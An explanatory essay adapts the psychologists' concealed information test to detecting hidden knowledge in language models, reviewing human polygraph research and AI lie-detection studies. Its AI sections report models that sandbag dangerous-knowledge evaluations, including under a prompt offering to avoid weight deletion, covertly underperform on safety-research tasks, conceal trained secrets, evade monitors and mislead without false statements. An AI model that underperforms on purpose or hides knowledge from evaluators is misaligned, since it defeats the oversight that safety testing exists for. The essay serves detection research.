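# Concealed information testing as a model for detecting hidden knowledge in AI

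## What a concealed information test is and what it could ask of a language model

A concealed information test checks whether a person recognises a detail that only someone involved in an event would know. Psychologists developed it for criminal investigations and first called it the guilty knowledge test. The examiner does not need a confession or even a truthful answer. AI researchers have recently adopted the same design to test language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for knowledge that their answers don't show.

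Suppose that someone has stolen an envelope from an office and the police have a suspect. Ambach, Assmann and colleagues (2012), in *Face and Voice as Social Stimuli Enhance Differential Physiological Responding*, describe a question an examiner could put. The examiner says that an object has gone missing from the office, asks "Is this the stolen object?", and shows five pictures one after another:

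- a pencil sharpener
- an envelope
- a highlighter
- a stapler
- a roll of sticky tape

The suspect says "no" each time. The envelope is the critical item, the true detail. The other four are decoys, false alternatives that someone who doesn't know the true detail could not tell apart from it. When a thief recognises the envelope, the fingers sweat a little more, breathing gets shallower, and the heart slows for a few seconds. The stapler has a weaker effect or none. The envelope has no special significance for a suspect who has never been near the office. That suspect will still react more to some pictures than to others, but the differences will follow no pattern.

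With five pictures, an innocent person will react most strongly to the envelope about one time in five by chance. The examiner therefore needs several questions, each about a different detail of the theft. In their experiment, Ambach and colleagues had students take nine objects from an office, including a key pendant, a cosmetic product and a wooden toy fruit, and asked one such question about each. They discarded the reaction to the first picture in each question because people tend to react strongly to the start of any series.

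A conventional polygraph examiner asks a question such as "Did you break into the shop?" and compares the suspect's arousal with their arousal on other questions. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (Ben-Shakhar, 2012) explains that no bodily response is specific to lying, and that in a real investigation the accusation arouses honest suspects as well as guilty ones. A recognition test compares the suspect's response to the crime-related picture with their responses to decoys, so a suspect who is merely nervous will be nervous about all five pictures. Police forces have mostly kept using the direct question, and in 2012 Ben-Shakhar found the recognition test in routine use only in Japan.

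A positive result shows only that the suspect recognizes the detail. An innocent suspect may know about the envelope because a detective mentioned it or a newspaper reported it. The question is useless for such a person, called an informed innocent, however well the examiner wrote it.

### Lykken's two experiments

Researchers had tried versions of the idea in the 1940s and early 1950s, but Ben-Shakhar credits two papers by the psychologist David Lykken, of the University of Minnesota, with drawing attention to it. One of them, *The GSR in the Detection of Guilt*, came out in 1959, and the American Polygraph Association (1978) reprinted it in its journal. GSR stands for galvanic skin response, a brief change in the skin's electrical resistance that comes with sweating.

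Lykken randomly assigned 49 male students to commit two mock crimes, one, or neither. For the "murder", a student knocked at an office, played a hand of poker with the assistant inside, lost, and learned that he owed a hundred dollars. He then pretended to kill the assistant and hid the weapon in a desk drawer. For the "theft", a student waited for a woman to leave her office, erased his name from her desk calendar, took an object such as a watch, and hid it in a locker.

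Another experimenter, who did not know what the student had done, then read him six multiple-choice questions about each crime. In one, the experimenter asked which drawer the murderer had hidden the weapon in and listed five drawers. The student sat blindfolded, with headphones on and electrodes on his fingers, and did not reply. Lykken had told the students that a guilty-looking response would bring an electric shock, but everyone got the shocks at the same fixed points. The shocks were only meant to make the students a bit more anxious, as a real suspect would be. In seven of the twelve questions, the true detail varied at random from student to student so that the experimenter could not give it away by tone of voice.

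Scoring followed a fixed rule that required no judgement. A question earned two points if the student's largest skin response was to the critical item and one point if his second largest was. The maximum score for a crime was twelve, and any score above six counted as guilty. The test gave a guilty result in 44 of the 50 interrogations (88%) about a crime the student had committed, and an innocent result in all 48 about a crime he had not committed. Ben-Shakhar's review reports the 88% as a share of guilty people, but it is a share of interrogations, which counts the 13 students who committed both crimes twice. Counted by person, the test put 44 of the 49 students in the correct one of four groups, compared with the quarter that would be expected from guessing.

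The test missed some of the "murderers", probably in part because they had not taken much in. Many said afterwards that they had never noticed the map on the wall or the chess set on the bookcase. A recognition test cannot detect a detail that the person did not store, and this will matter just as much for machines.

The students also had little reason to try to beat the test and didn't know how. Lykken's next paper, *The Validity of the Guilty Knowledge Technique* (1960; reprinted by the American Polygraph Association, 1978), addressed both problems. Its 20 subjects included medical students, psychologists, psychiatrists and secretaries. Each got a fifteen-minute lecture on how the method works, practised producing false skin responses, and could win $10 by beating the scoring system. Lykken also told them the best strategy, which was to react at random to the wrong alternatives.

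This experiment did not involve a crime. Each person had earlier answered 25 questions about their own life, such as their father's first name or a street they had lived on as a child. For the test, Lykken mixed those answers with the answers of four other people, and the task was to identify the person's own set from their skin responses alone. He ranked the five responses to each question by size, then checked whether the ranks for each set of 25 answers were lopsided in any direction, rather than just looking for large reactions. Someone who faked large reactions to all the wrong answers could therefore still be identified, because they would react least to the right ones.

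The method matched all 20 people to their own answers, whereas guessing would have matched one in five. Wrong sets of answers scored on average about 44% as high as the person's own set, and the highest reached 86%, so the person's own set usually scored well above the others.

The result is impressive, but narrower than "100% accurate" suggests. The true set was always among the five, so the study included no innocent people and doesn't measure how often the method would accuse one. People also remember their mother's name more reliably than they notice a chess set. Later studies of the test have had less uniform results overall.

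### When a language model gives the wrong answer

Suppose a language model answers B to a multiple-choice question whose correct option is C. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) observes that a model hiding the correct answer and a model that never knew it can give the same wrong answer, and borrows the concealed information test to tell them apart.

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a passage as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These are its output probabilities. The program picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

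A language model computes with its weights, typically billions of numbers that are learned in training and ordinarily stay fixed once the model is in use. When the model processes a text, it produces another set of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. These are the intermediate results it uses to compute its output probabilities. The activations differ from question to question, and they can in principle carry information that never reaches the answer.

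Dingeto defines "knowing" and "concealing" by behaviour that anyone can check. A model knows the answer to a question if it answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal the answer. It conceals the answer if it knows it in this sense but gives a wrong one.

**Underperforming on a dangerous-knowledge test.** AI developers test whether a model knows things that would help someone make a weapon, and use the results to help decide how many safeguards it needs. One common set of questions, WMDP, covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test of this kind. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses a prompt that explicitly invites it. The prompt tells the model that if it turns out to have advanced knowledge of these subjects, it will not be deployed and its weights will be deleted, and that it can give incorrect answers to avoid this. It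 also names a wrong option. A model that follows the suggestion gets the same score as one that lacks the knowledge. Earlier work cited in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found that leading models could do badly on the dangerous questions while maintaining their performance elsewhere.

Sandbagging is hard to detect from the outside. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team tried to identify which ones. The sandbaggers were "password-locked", meaning they were trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a certain string, which let the experimenters confirm that the models still had the ability. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly and had wrongly labeled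 all three normal models as sandbaggers. When they were also allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly. These results offer little reassurance, although a model that sandbags by accident might be easier to catch, since the red team trained its models specifically to fool auditors.

The worry applies to current models too. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Transformer, a publication covering AI, quoted OpenAI's blunter statement in the same document that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

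*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a different kind of underperformance, which came to light in November. It quotes an OpenAI report in which Astra met about 10% of the marking criteria when testers presented coding tasks as safety research, and about 16% when they presented matched tasks as capabilities work. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said there was no evidence that this was strategic. The gap shows that the model could have done better, but not why it didn't. A recognition test would be of little use here because a half-finished program has no single right answer to recognise. WMDP questions each have one, so the correct option can serve as the critical item and the others as decoys.

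In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact but deny having it. One model learned from 500 example questions, on subjects such as health and lifestyle, to give advice that suits a female user. When asked directly for the user's gender, it replies that it has no information about that. Another was trained to play a version of the game Taboo in which it gives hints about a secret word, "gold", but never says it. An examiner could test this second model much as in the stolen envelope example, with "gold" as the critical item and other words that fit the hints equally well as decoys. The gender secret makes a worse question because it allows only one decoy.

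Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as whatever lets it answer the WMDP biology questions. When the model gets those questions wrong afterwards, the training may have removed the knowledge or only kept it from affecting the model's answers. Dingeto cites several studies in which a little more training brought back much of the "forgotten" ability, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a shallow attempt at unlearning could accidentally produce a sandbagging model. To test whether the knowledge remains, an examiner would put the same questions to the model before and after unlearning and check whether the right option still stands out from the decoys.

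An examiner can't attach electrodes to a language model, so the responses they can measure depend on their access to it. With black-box access, the examiner can only send text and read the model's answers, so they have to look for a pattern in its choices over many questions. They can also roughly estimate the output probabilities by asking the same question many times. With white-box access, the examiner can read the model's activations while it processes each option, as Dingeto does.

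Black-box techniques, which don't read a model's activations, can work better than techniques that do. Cywiński and colleagues found strong signs of "female" in their model's activations while it was denying any knowledge of the user's gender, though they chose their clearest examples to show this. Their most effective technique, however, was to write the beginning of the model's reply, "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This result is useful for outside auditors, who as of 2025 generally had access only to a model's answers, even when they tested it before release.

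## Why recognition shows in people and how accurate the test is

A thief who sees the stolen envelope sweats involuntarily. Most researchers explain this as an orienting response, the automatic reaction of body and attention to anything new or significant. After an unexpected noise, people pause, breathe more shallowly and sweat slightly. If the noise repeats, the reaction fades, which psychologists call habituation. A stimulus that matters to the person, such as their own name, draws a stronger reaction that fades more slowly.

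The envelope is, if anything, the most familiar of the five objects to the thief, so it must stand out because of its significance rather than its novelty. Lykken made this argument in 1974. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad, in *The validity of psychophysiological detection of information with the Guilty Knowledge Test*, quote his prediction that a guilty person will react most to the right item "whether he is frightened and aroused or calm and indifferent", as long as he recognises it.

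Several findings fit this explanation. The critical item produces the bodily changes typical of orienting, and these changes shrink with repetition. Ben-Shakhar notes that they are also larger when the critical item appears less often. People who remember the details better are easier to detect. The test even works on people who stay silent and have no particular reason to hide anything, so it requires neither lying nor fear of punishment.

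### Orienting and the effort to stay calm

Two findings fit poorly with the idea that a critical item triggers an ordinary orienting response. After an ordinary orienting stimulus, the heart slows for about one to five seconds and then recovers, but after a critical item it can stay slow for fifteen seconds. The second finding concerns the startle reflex, such as the blink that follows a sudden loud noise. If the critical item drew extra attention, it should alter this reflex more than a decoy does, but Verschuere and colleagues looked for that difference in 2007 and did not find it. They suggested that people might be holding back a response.

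Later researchers combined the two ideas. *Countering information leakage in the Concealed Information Test* (Geven, Verschuere and colleagues, 2022) summarises their account, in which a guilty person orients to the critical item and also tries to suppress the arousal that comes with recognising it. On this account, skin conductance mainly tracks the orienting, while heart rate slows and breathing becomes shallower mainly because of the effort to stay calm.

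Some independent evidence supports the skin conductance half of this explanation. Zimmer and Richter (2022), in *Novelty detection and orienting*, presented 144 people with new stimuli and varied whether the instructions made those stimuli important. They concluded that skin conductance reflects involuntary orienting, whereas heart rate also depends on where people deliberately direct their attention. But they did not use a concealed information test, and voluntary attention is different from suppressing arousal.

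Eye movements can reflect recognition first and then concealment. *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people saw four faces at once and tried to hide that they knew one of them. They looked at the familiar face early on and then avoided it. Pupils, however, widen both when people conceal what they know and when they reveal it, which suggests that pupil size is more closely tied to recognition than to concealment.

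Reaction times may involve another kind of restraint. In this version of the test, a person presses "yes" for a few target words learned beforehand and "no" for every other word, including the critical items. A thief who recognises "ring" has to hold back a "yes", which takes time. Suchotzki, Kakavand and Gamer (2019), in *Validity of the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test in a Prison Sample*, reasoned that offenders might show a larger effect, since some research suggests they are worse at holding back responses. The researchers asked 27 inmates of a German youth detention centre and 25 other young men to imagine stealing a ring and a smartphone.

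The inmates took 1,033 milliseconds on average to respond to critical words and 744 to decoys. The other men took 1,017 and 786. These results only partly support the theory. The gap was a bit wider for the inmates, but not by more than chance could explain. The inmates pressed the wrong key more often on critical words (11.6% of the time, against 4.4%), as the theory predicted, but a separate test of holding back responses did not predict who would show a large effect on either measure.

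The P300, a brain wave that occurs about 300 to 800 milliseconds after a stimulus, has a similar pair of explanations. It grows with the stimulus's relevance to the person, so it may reflect recognition of something important. It may also reflect the mental effort of suppressing what one knows. In *Decoding deception with the P300*, Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner say that both probably contribute.

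### Pooled laboratory results

In 2003 Ben-Shakhar and Elaad pooled 80 laboratory studies of skin conductance, which contained 169 experimental conditions. They used a measure called *d* to show how well each condition separated people with the knowledge from people without it. *d* is the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. Zero means the averages are equal, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. For studies that tested only knowledgeable people, *d* compares their responses to critical items with their responses to decoys.

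The average effect size (*d*) was 1.55, but it depended heavily on what people had to hide. It was between 1.1 and 1.3 when they had picked a card or memorised code words, 1.58 for personal details such as a name or date of birth, and 2.09 for mock crimes. This ordering makes sense if the response depends on how significant the item is to the person, because stealing an envelope means more to people than picking a card. The average was 3.12 in the ten mock-crime conditions where participants also had a reason to beat the test, answered "no" aloud, and were asked at least five questions.

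Meijer and colleagues compared four measures in 2014, using only tests with mock crimes or personal details. The average for skin conductance was again 1.55. Suchotzki, Kakavand and Gamer report that the averages were 1.11 for breathing and 0.89 for heart rate. The P300 had the highest average, 1.89, but it clearly outperformed skin conductance only in tests of personal details, not in mock crimes. Ben-Shakhar noted that one laboratory had produced 80% of the P300 studies in an earlier version of the analysis.

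Knappe and colleagues updated the P300 figure in 2025 with 54 sets of results and got a lower average, 1.59 (95% confidence interval for the average: 1.38 to 1.80). They would expect a new study's result to fall within a much wider range, from 0.31 to 2.87, and at the bottom of that range the test would barely work. All but five of the 54 sets had fewer than 20 knowledgeable participants, so small samples explain some of the variation, but they also found real differences between studies.

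In *Lying Takes Time*, Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues pooled 114 reaction-time studies of several lying tasks. The 34 that used a concealed information test, with 1,063 participants, gave an effect size (*d*) of 1.30. People took about 49 milliseconds longer to respond to critical items than to decoys. With less important details, such as peripheral features of a mock crime, *d* fell to 0.74.

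This 1.30 measures how consistently knowledgeable people slow down, without comparing them to anyone else, so it is not comparable with the other figures. If the differences follow a bell curve, about nine in ten knowledgeable people would be slower on the critical items, but so would about half of the people who knew nothing, by chance. The figure may also be somewhat high, because the full set of 114 studies showed signs that weak results had gone unpublished, and the correction for this covers only the full set.

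### How many people a given *d* would misclassify

If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and the examiner puts the cut-off halfway between the two averages, the share of each group on the wrong side is $\Phi(-d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point. For a *d* of 1.55, the test would misclassify 22% of the guilty and 22% of the innocent.

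Few police forces would accept so many false accusations. An examiner can raise the cut-off until only 5% of innocent people exceed it, but then many more guilty people escape. These are the error rates that each average would imply:

| Measure | *d* | Errors in each group with a halfway cut-off | Guilty people missed at 5% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skin conductance, all studies | 1.55 | 22% | 54% |
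| Skin conductance, mock crimes | 2.09 | 15% | 33% |
| Skin conductance, ten best conditions | 3.12 | 6% | 7% |
| Breathing | 1.11 | 29% | 70% |
| Heart rate | 0.89 | 33% | 77% |
| P300, 2014 average | 1.89 | 17% | 40% |
| P300, 2025 average | 1.59 | 21% | 52% |

The skin conductance figures in the table are probably too optimistic. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad also report the chance that a randomly chosen guilty person scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Under the same assumptions this equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, which is 0.99 for a *d* of 3.12, but their direct average of this measure over the ten best conditions was 0.95. A few studies with very large effects can raise the average *d* while hardly changing the other measure, which can't exceed 1. A value of 0.95 implies an error rate of about 12% with a halfway cut-off, twice the figure in the table. For all the studies together,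 the same calculation gives 27% instead of 22%.

Accuracy could be higher than the table shows, because each row uses only one measure, and several experiments have found that combining bodily measures works better than using the best single one. The results of older reviews that counted correctly classified people also look better than those in the top row. One review of fifteen mock-crime studies found that the test correctly classified 81% of guilty participants and 96% of innocent ones.

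### More questions and stronger motives

The test is much more accurate with more questions. In the 2003 analysis, studies with at least five questions had an average *d* of 2.35, against 1.29 for those with fewer. Repeating the same few questions barely improved accuracy.

Asking more questions makes the test more accurate, as a simplified example shows. Suppose each question has five options, and a guilty person reacts most strongly to the critical item (a "hit") three times in four, while an innocent person does so one time in five. With two questions, an examiner who requires a hit on both catches 56% of the guilty and accuses 4% of the innocent. With six questions, an examiner who requires at least four hits catches 83% and accuses fewer than 2%. Real questions are less independent and vary in quality, and an investigator who needs six may have to include details that the culprit never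 noticed.

Participants with a reason to beat the test, such as a cash reward, were easier to detect from skin conductance than those without one (1.84 against 1.36). Both theories can explain this, since a reward makes the critical item more significant and also gives people more reason to suppress their reaction. For reaction times, however, the average effect was slightly, but not reliably, smaller when participants were told to avoid detection.

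It is hard to know how far the benefit extends, because suspects have much more at stake than volunteers. In 1966 Kugelmass and Lieblich gave Israeli police trainees a card test described in three ways: as a check of the equipment, an attempt to detect their reactions, and an assessment of whether they were fit for police service. Skin responses identified the card about equally well each time. In a 1981 experiment, threatening people with an electric shock if the polygraph classified them as guilty made no difference either. These results suggest that stress doesn't ruin the test, although neither experiment put people at risk of prison.

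The effects of motivation, number of questions and type of experiment are also hard to separate. Mock-crime studies tend to use more questions and stronger incentives than card tests, which may explain part of their advantage.

### Results from criminal cases

Two studies of Israeli police cases, published by Elaad in 1990 and by Elaad and colleagues in 1992, had less favorable results. The false positive rate was low, at 2% in the earlier study, which measured skin conductance, and 5% in the later one, which also measured breathing. But the test missed 42% of guilty suspects in the earlier study and 20% in the later one.

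Part of the explanation could be a strict cut-off. As the table shows, even a laboratory test with a *d* of 1.55 would miss about half of guilty people if the cut-off were strict enough that only 5% of innocent people were accused. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad therefore also calculated *d* for the police cases, using skin conductance alone, and got 1.49. That is close to the laboratory average for personal details but well below the 2.09 for mock crimes.

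They offer several reasons for the shortfall. The police examiners averaged only about two questions per suspect and gave the test straight after a conventional polygraph examination, when the suspects' reactions may already have habituated. And in most experiments, researchers make sure participants learn every critical detail, then test them almost immediately. A real burglar may overlook some details, as Lykken's "murderers" did, and the police may not find him for months. When Elaad tested people two days to a week after a mock crime, several had forgotten one or two of the four critical details.

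These explanations are plausible, but two studies can't show how much each one matters. The low false positive rates are more encouraging because they suggest that few critical details had leaked to innocent suspects in these cases.

Japan has far more experience with the test. *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* (Matsuda, Nittono and Allen, 2012) reports that about 100 examiners there carry out roughly 5,000 tests a year. The examiners work for police forensic laboratories and do not investigate the cases. Japanese courts have accepted the results as evidence since the 1960s, but usually give them little weight. In 2022, Geven and colleagues still described Japan as the only country to use the test regularly, although examiners in Poland and Lithuania can use it too.

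Elsewhere, many examiners prefer the conventional polygraph test or believe that recognition tests are impractical in real cases. In surveys from the 1990s, more than 70% of the psychologists who responded considered the recognition test scientifically sound, so a lack of scientific support does not explain their reluctance.

Japanese examiners begin by asking the suspect to memorise a number on a card, then check which bodily measures respond when that number comes up, since this varies between people. In one study, about a quarter of people showed no skin response to orienting stimuli, and one guilty suspect in a Japanese case reacted consistently only in breathing. Since 2003 the examiners have recorded skin conductance, heart rate, breathing and the pulse in the finger together. They judge each question separately and leave investigators to decide what the results imply about guilt. In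 a robbery by several people, for example, which details a suspect recognises may suggest whether he planned it or kept watch.

Kobayashi and colleagues analysed 113 questions put to 38 suspects in such cases. Later investigation confirmed that all of them had recognised the critical items. Skin conductance alone detected their recognition on 52.5% of the questions, heart rate on 49.5%, breathing on 38.1%, and finger pulse on 26.2%.

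These figures are low partly because each comes from a single measure on a single question, whereas examiners combine all the measures and usually ask about several details. The figures also don't measure false positives, because everyone in the sample had the knowledge. About one comparison in ten would have passed the lenient statistical threshold by chance, so 26.2% for finger pulse is a weak signal.

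Heart rate almost matched skin conductance in the Japanese cases, although it is the weakest of the four measures in laboratory studies. *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity* (2026) reports no reliable difference in heart rate between responses with and without concealed knowledge in a sample of 28 people. In the Japanese cases, Kobayashi and colleagues measured heart rate 16 to 20 seconds after each item, long after an ordinary orienting response would have ended. Real suspects may try harder than volunteers to suppress their arousal, which would slow the heart for longer, but there was no comparison group to test this.

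### Eye tracking against the polygraph

In 2026 Celniak and colleagues gave 39 people two recognition tests, one with a polygraph and one with an eye tracker. Twenty of them had first taken a key from a lecturer's jacket, entered his office, logged into his email and copied out exam questions. The other nineteen knew nothing about this.

For the polygraph test, participants saw the pictures one at a time and named each one aloud. An examiner who did not know who was guilty used Lykken's points system to score their skin responses to four questions. For the eye-tracking test, participants saw four pictures at once, one of them critical, and simply looked at them for seven and a half seconds. This test had seven questions, each repeated three times with the pictures in different positions. A program then classified people mainly by how long and how often they looked at the pictures, and by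 their pupil size.

The eye-tracking test classified 37 of the 39 people correctly (95%), missing two guilty people and misclassifying no innocent ones. The polygraph test classified 30 of 34 correctly (88%), with two errors among the guilty and two among the innocent. The researchers had excluded the other five people because their recordings showed signs of deliberate breathing or movement. If those five inconclusive results count as failures, the polygraph's accuracy falls to 77%.

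The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and the comparison favoured the eye tracker in several ways. The eye-tracking test had more questions and repetitions, and it showed the pictures side by side. The researchers also tried three kinds of classifier, tuned each one's settings, and emphasised the best. The other two got only 64% and 74% right. They tested each classifier on people it had not been trained on, but they chose the settings using results from the same 39 people, which tends to make accuracy look better than it would be on a new group.

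## Why test a model for recognition instead of lying, and what that assumes

Psychologists began testing for recognition instead of lying because no bodily response is specific to lying. AI researchers have had a similar problem with language models. Several teams have built detectors of lies or concealment that did well on familiar examples but failed on new ones, often because the detector had learned to detect something that merely accompanied the lies.

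### Detectors that learned the wrong thing

In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tried to catch sandbagging with a classifier that tells deceptive text from honest text using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text. The classifier caught 89% of deceptive cases when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model. It had learned to tell the models apart, and could also separate one honest model from another.

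A second approach, in which a trusted model reads the answers and rates how suspicious they are, has a related fault. The suspicion ratings tended to be higher when answers were wrong (the correlation between correctness and suspicion was −0.66), so they are little help to an examiner who already knows an answer is wrong and wants to know why. Checking whether a model behaves consistently across contexts worked better, catching 67% of cases with 5% false positives.

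Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, looked for signs of concealment in text that had nothing to do with the hidden subject. They used further training or prompt instructions to make models conceal what they knew about one of five subjects, such as athletes or wars. They then had the concealing models and their honest counterparts write short stories, and tested whether a classifier could tell the two groups' stories apart.

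Concealment taught by further training was easy to detect. The classifier was right more than 95% of the time, even with a model and a subject it had not been trained on. It could detect this kind of concealment at every model size tested, up to 32 billion parameters (weights). But the further-trained models also wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more, so the classifier may have detected damage from the training. Concealment by prompt was harder to detect. On models of about 7 to 12 billion parameters, the classifier was right at most 73% of the time, even when it had trained on the same model's stories. On Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, it did no better than chance and gave every story the same label.

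An examiner who suspects what the model is hiding has an easier task, because they can ask about it. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) studied the answers themselves, using about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, the prompt threatened a chess-playing model with deletion if it played too well. In another, a star next to a wrong option led the model to choose it, and the model then justified its choice without mentioning the star.

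Gemma 3 models were trained to answer "Did you lie?" on half of the kinds of lie, then tested on the other half. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie. On unfamiliar kinds it was 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without the extra training. Detectors trained on other lies almost never caught sandbagging.

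A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers simply asked it, so lie detection may improve as models do. But some of the transcripts contained an explicit instruction to lie, which makes a lie easy to spot.

Lies are also hard to identify. A lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a researcher who labels one has to know what the model believes. Hopkins and colleagues asked each question neutrally, then again under pressure, and counted a contradiction as a possible lie. When GPT-5 reviewed these labels, about a quarter changed. The model that followed the star may have no access to the reason for its choice, in which case it made up an explanation without really lying.

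In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found the same problem in models that researchers had trained to lie. A model that has learned to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it automatically. They found little evidence that most of the seven model families they examined held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One model, from Cywiński and colleagues, was trained to hide its knowledge that the user is female, but on new tasks it assumed a male user 23% of the time.

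Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning shows the hidden belief. Three detectors that use activations or output probabilities had median accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for, where 0.5 is guessing. On the trained models, their medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A judge that read the models' reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had selected reasoning that revealed the belief. They acknowledge that this is circular, since proving that a test model is lying already requires a way to detect its true belief.

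Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead without saying anything false.

### The argument for testing recognition

A recognition test avoids several of these problems. Nobody has to decide whether an answer is a lie. And because the examiner compares options within one question, put to one model, differences in style between models can't produce the result. The argument for the test has four premises:

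1. The model has stored the detail.
2. A model that has not stored it responds to the critical item and the decoys alike.
3. Storing the detail changes some response that the examiner can measure.
4. That change remains while the model denies the knowledge or gives a wrong answer.

In a real test, the examiner doesn't know whether the model has stored the detail, and uses the other premises to find out. If the correct option stands out, concluding that the model knows the detail assumes that an ignorant model would treat all the options alike. If nothing stands out, concluding that the model doesn't know it assumes that stored knowledge always leaves a measurable trace, even when the model denies having it. The second assumption is more demanding, and the evidence for it is weaker.

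### Storing an answer and producing it

Language models store many facts that they fail to give when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage leading up to it, without first reasoning in writing. By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Yet without written reasoning, they could not reliably answer ordinary questions about roughly a quarter to a third of them.

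The definitions account for some of that gap. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tasks, but as known only if it could answer all four versions of a question. Testing the same facts in two formats gives more convincing evidence. A model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band played its first gig there. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the direction Wikipedia gives them and 74% in reverse. When the questions were multiple-choice, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models, which shows that they could recognise answers they could not produce.

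Activations can show this too. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured a model's knowledge of a question by pairing every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculating $K$, the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. They calculated $K$ once from the model's outputs and once with a readout, a simple classifier they trained to judge from activations whether an answer is correct.

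One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of producing it | Readout score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
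| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers by output probability and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so $K = 3/8$. The readout scores both correct answers above all the wrong ones, which gives $K = 1$. The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

Across about 1,700 questions and three models, $K$ was on average 40% higher with the readout than with the best measure based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, largely because Llama did well when asked whether a given answer was true. In 9% of questions, the readout ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. But those tries all used the same wording of the question, and Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context might have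 brought out some of these answers.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had models answer each question 30 times and used a readout to choose among the answers. For some kinds of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over the usual ways of choosing. The gains were largest where the model's output did not favor the correct answer.

A third method needs only the model's text. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes giving a model the first token of the correct answer to see whether it can complete it. As a control, the researchers also supply decoys, which are the first tokens of wrong answers that are of the same type and equally likely beforehand.

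Storing a fact therefore often makes a measurable difference, but these experiments also show that a model can recognise an answer and fail to give it without hiding anything. Gekhman and colleagues call the gap they found "hidden knowledge", although their models had no reason to hide it. A narrower meaning is more useful for a recognition test. Knowledge is hidden if the model gives the correct answer when nothing discourages it, but is currently withholding it. It is absent if the model never learned it. It is erased if an earlier version had it and no prompt, password or other trigger can now bring it back. This is Dingeto's line between hidden and erased knowledge, so knowledge that only further training could restore counts as erased.

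The model has stored the Volvo answer but can't retrieve it, so the answer fits none of these definitions. To rule out this kind of failure, an examiner has to show that the model can answer the same question, in the same format, under honest conditions. Otherwise, the examiner can't tell failed retrieval from deception.

The format also limits what the result means for safety. A model that can pick the right option in a WMDP question might be unable to produce the answer without seeing the options, let alone guide someone through the work. Recognition shows that the information is in the model, but finding out whether a user could extract it requires a different test.

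### What else could make an answer stand out

A model that doesn't know the answer does not always treat the options alike. In Dingeto's experiments, the readout picked the correct one of four options 28 to 40% of the time on questions the models didn't know, compared with 25% by chance. Either the correct options were slightly easier to guess, or the models had partial knowledge. The examiner should therefore compare a result with this unknown-item baseline instead of with chance.

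A model may also deduce the answer instead of remembering it. Calderon and colleagues found that written reasoning let models answer 5 to 20% of the questions about facts they had apparently not stored. A burglary suspect who has never been inside the office can't deduce which drawer held the envelope, but a model can often use general chemistry to eliminate two of four options. This difference matters a great deal if the examiner wants to know whether a particular document was in the model's training data, but it may not matter if the examiner wants to know whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

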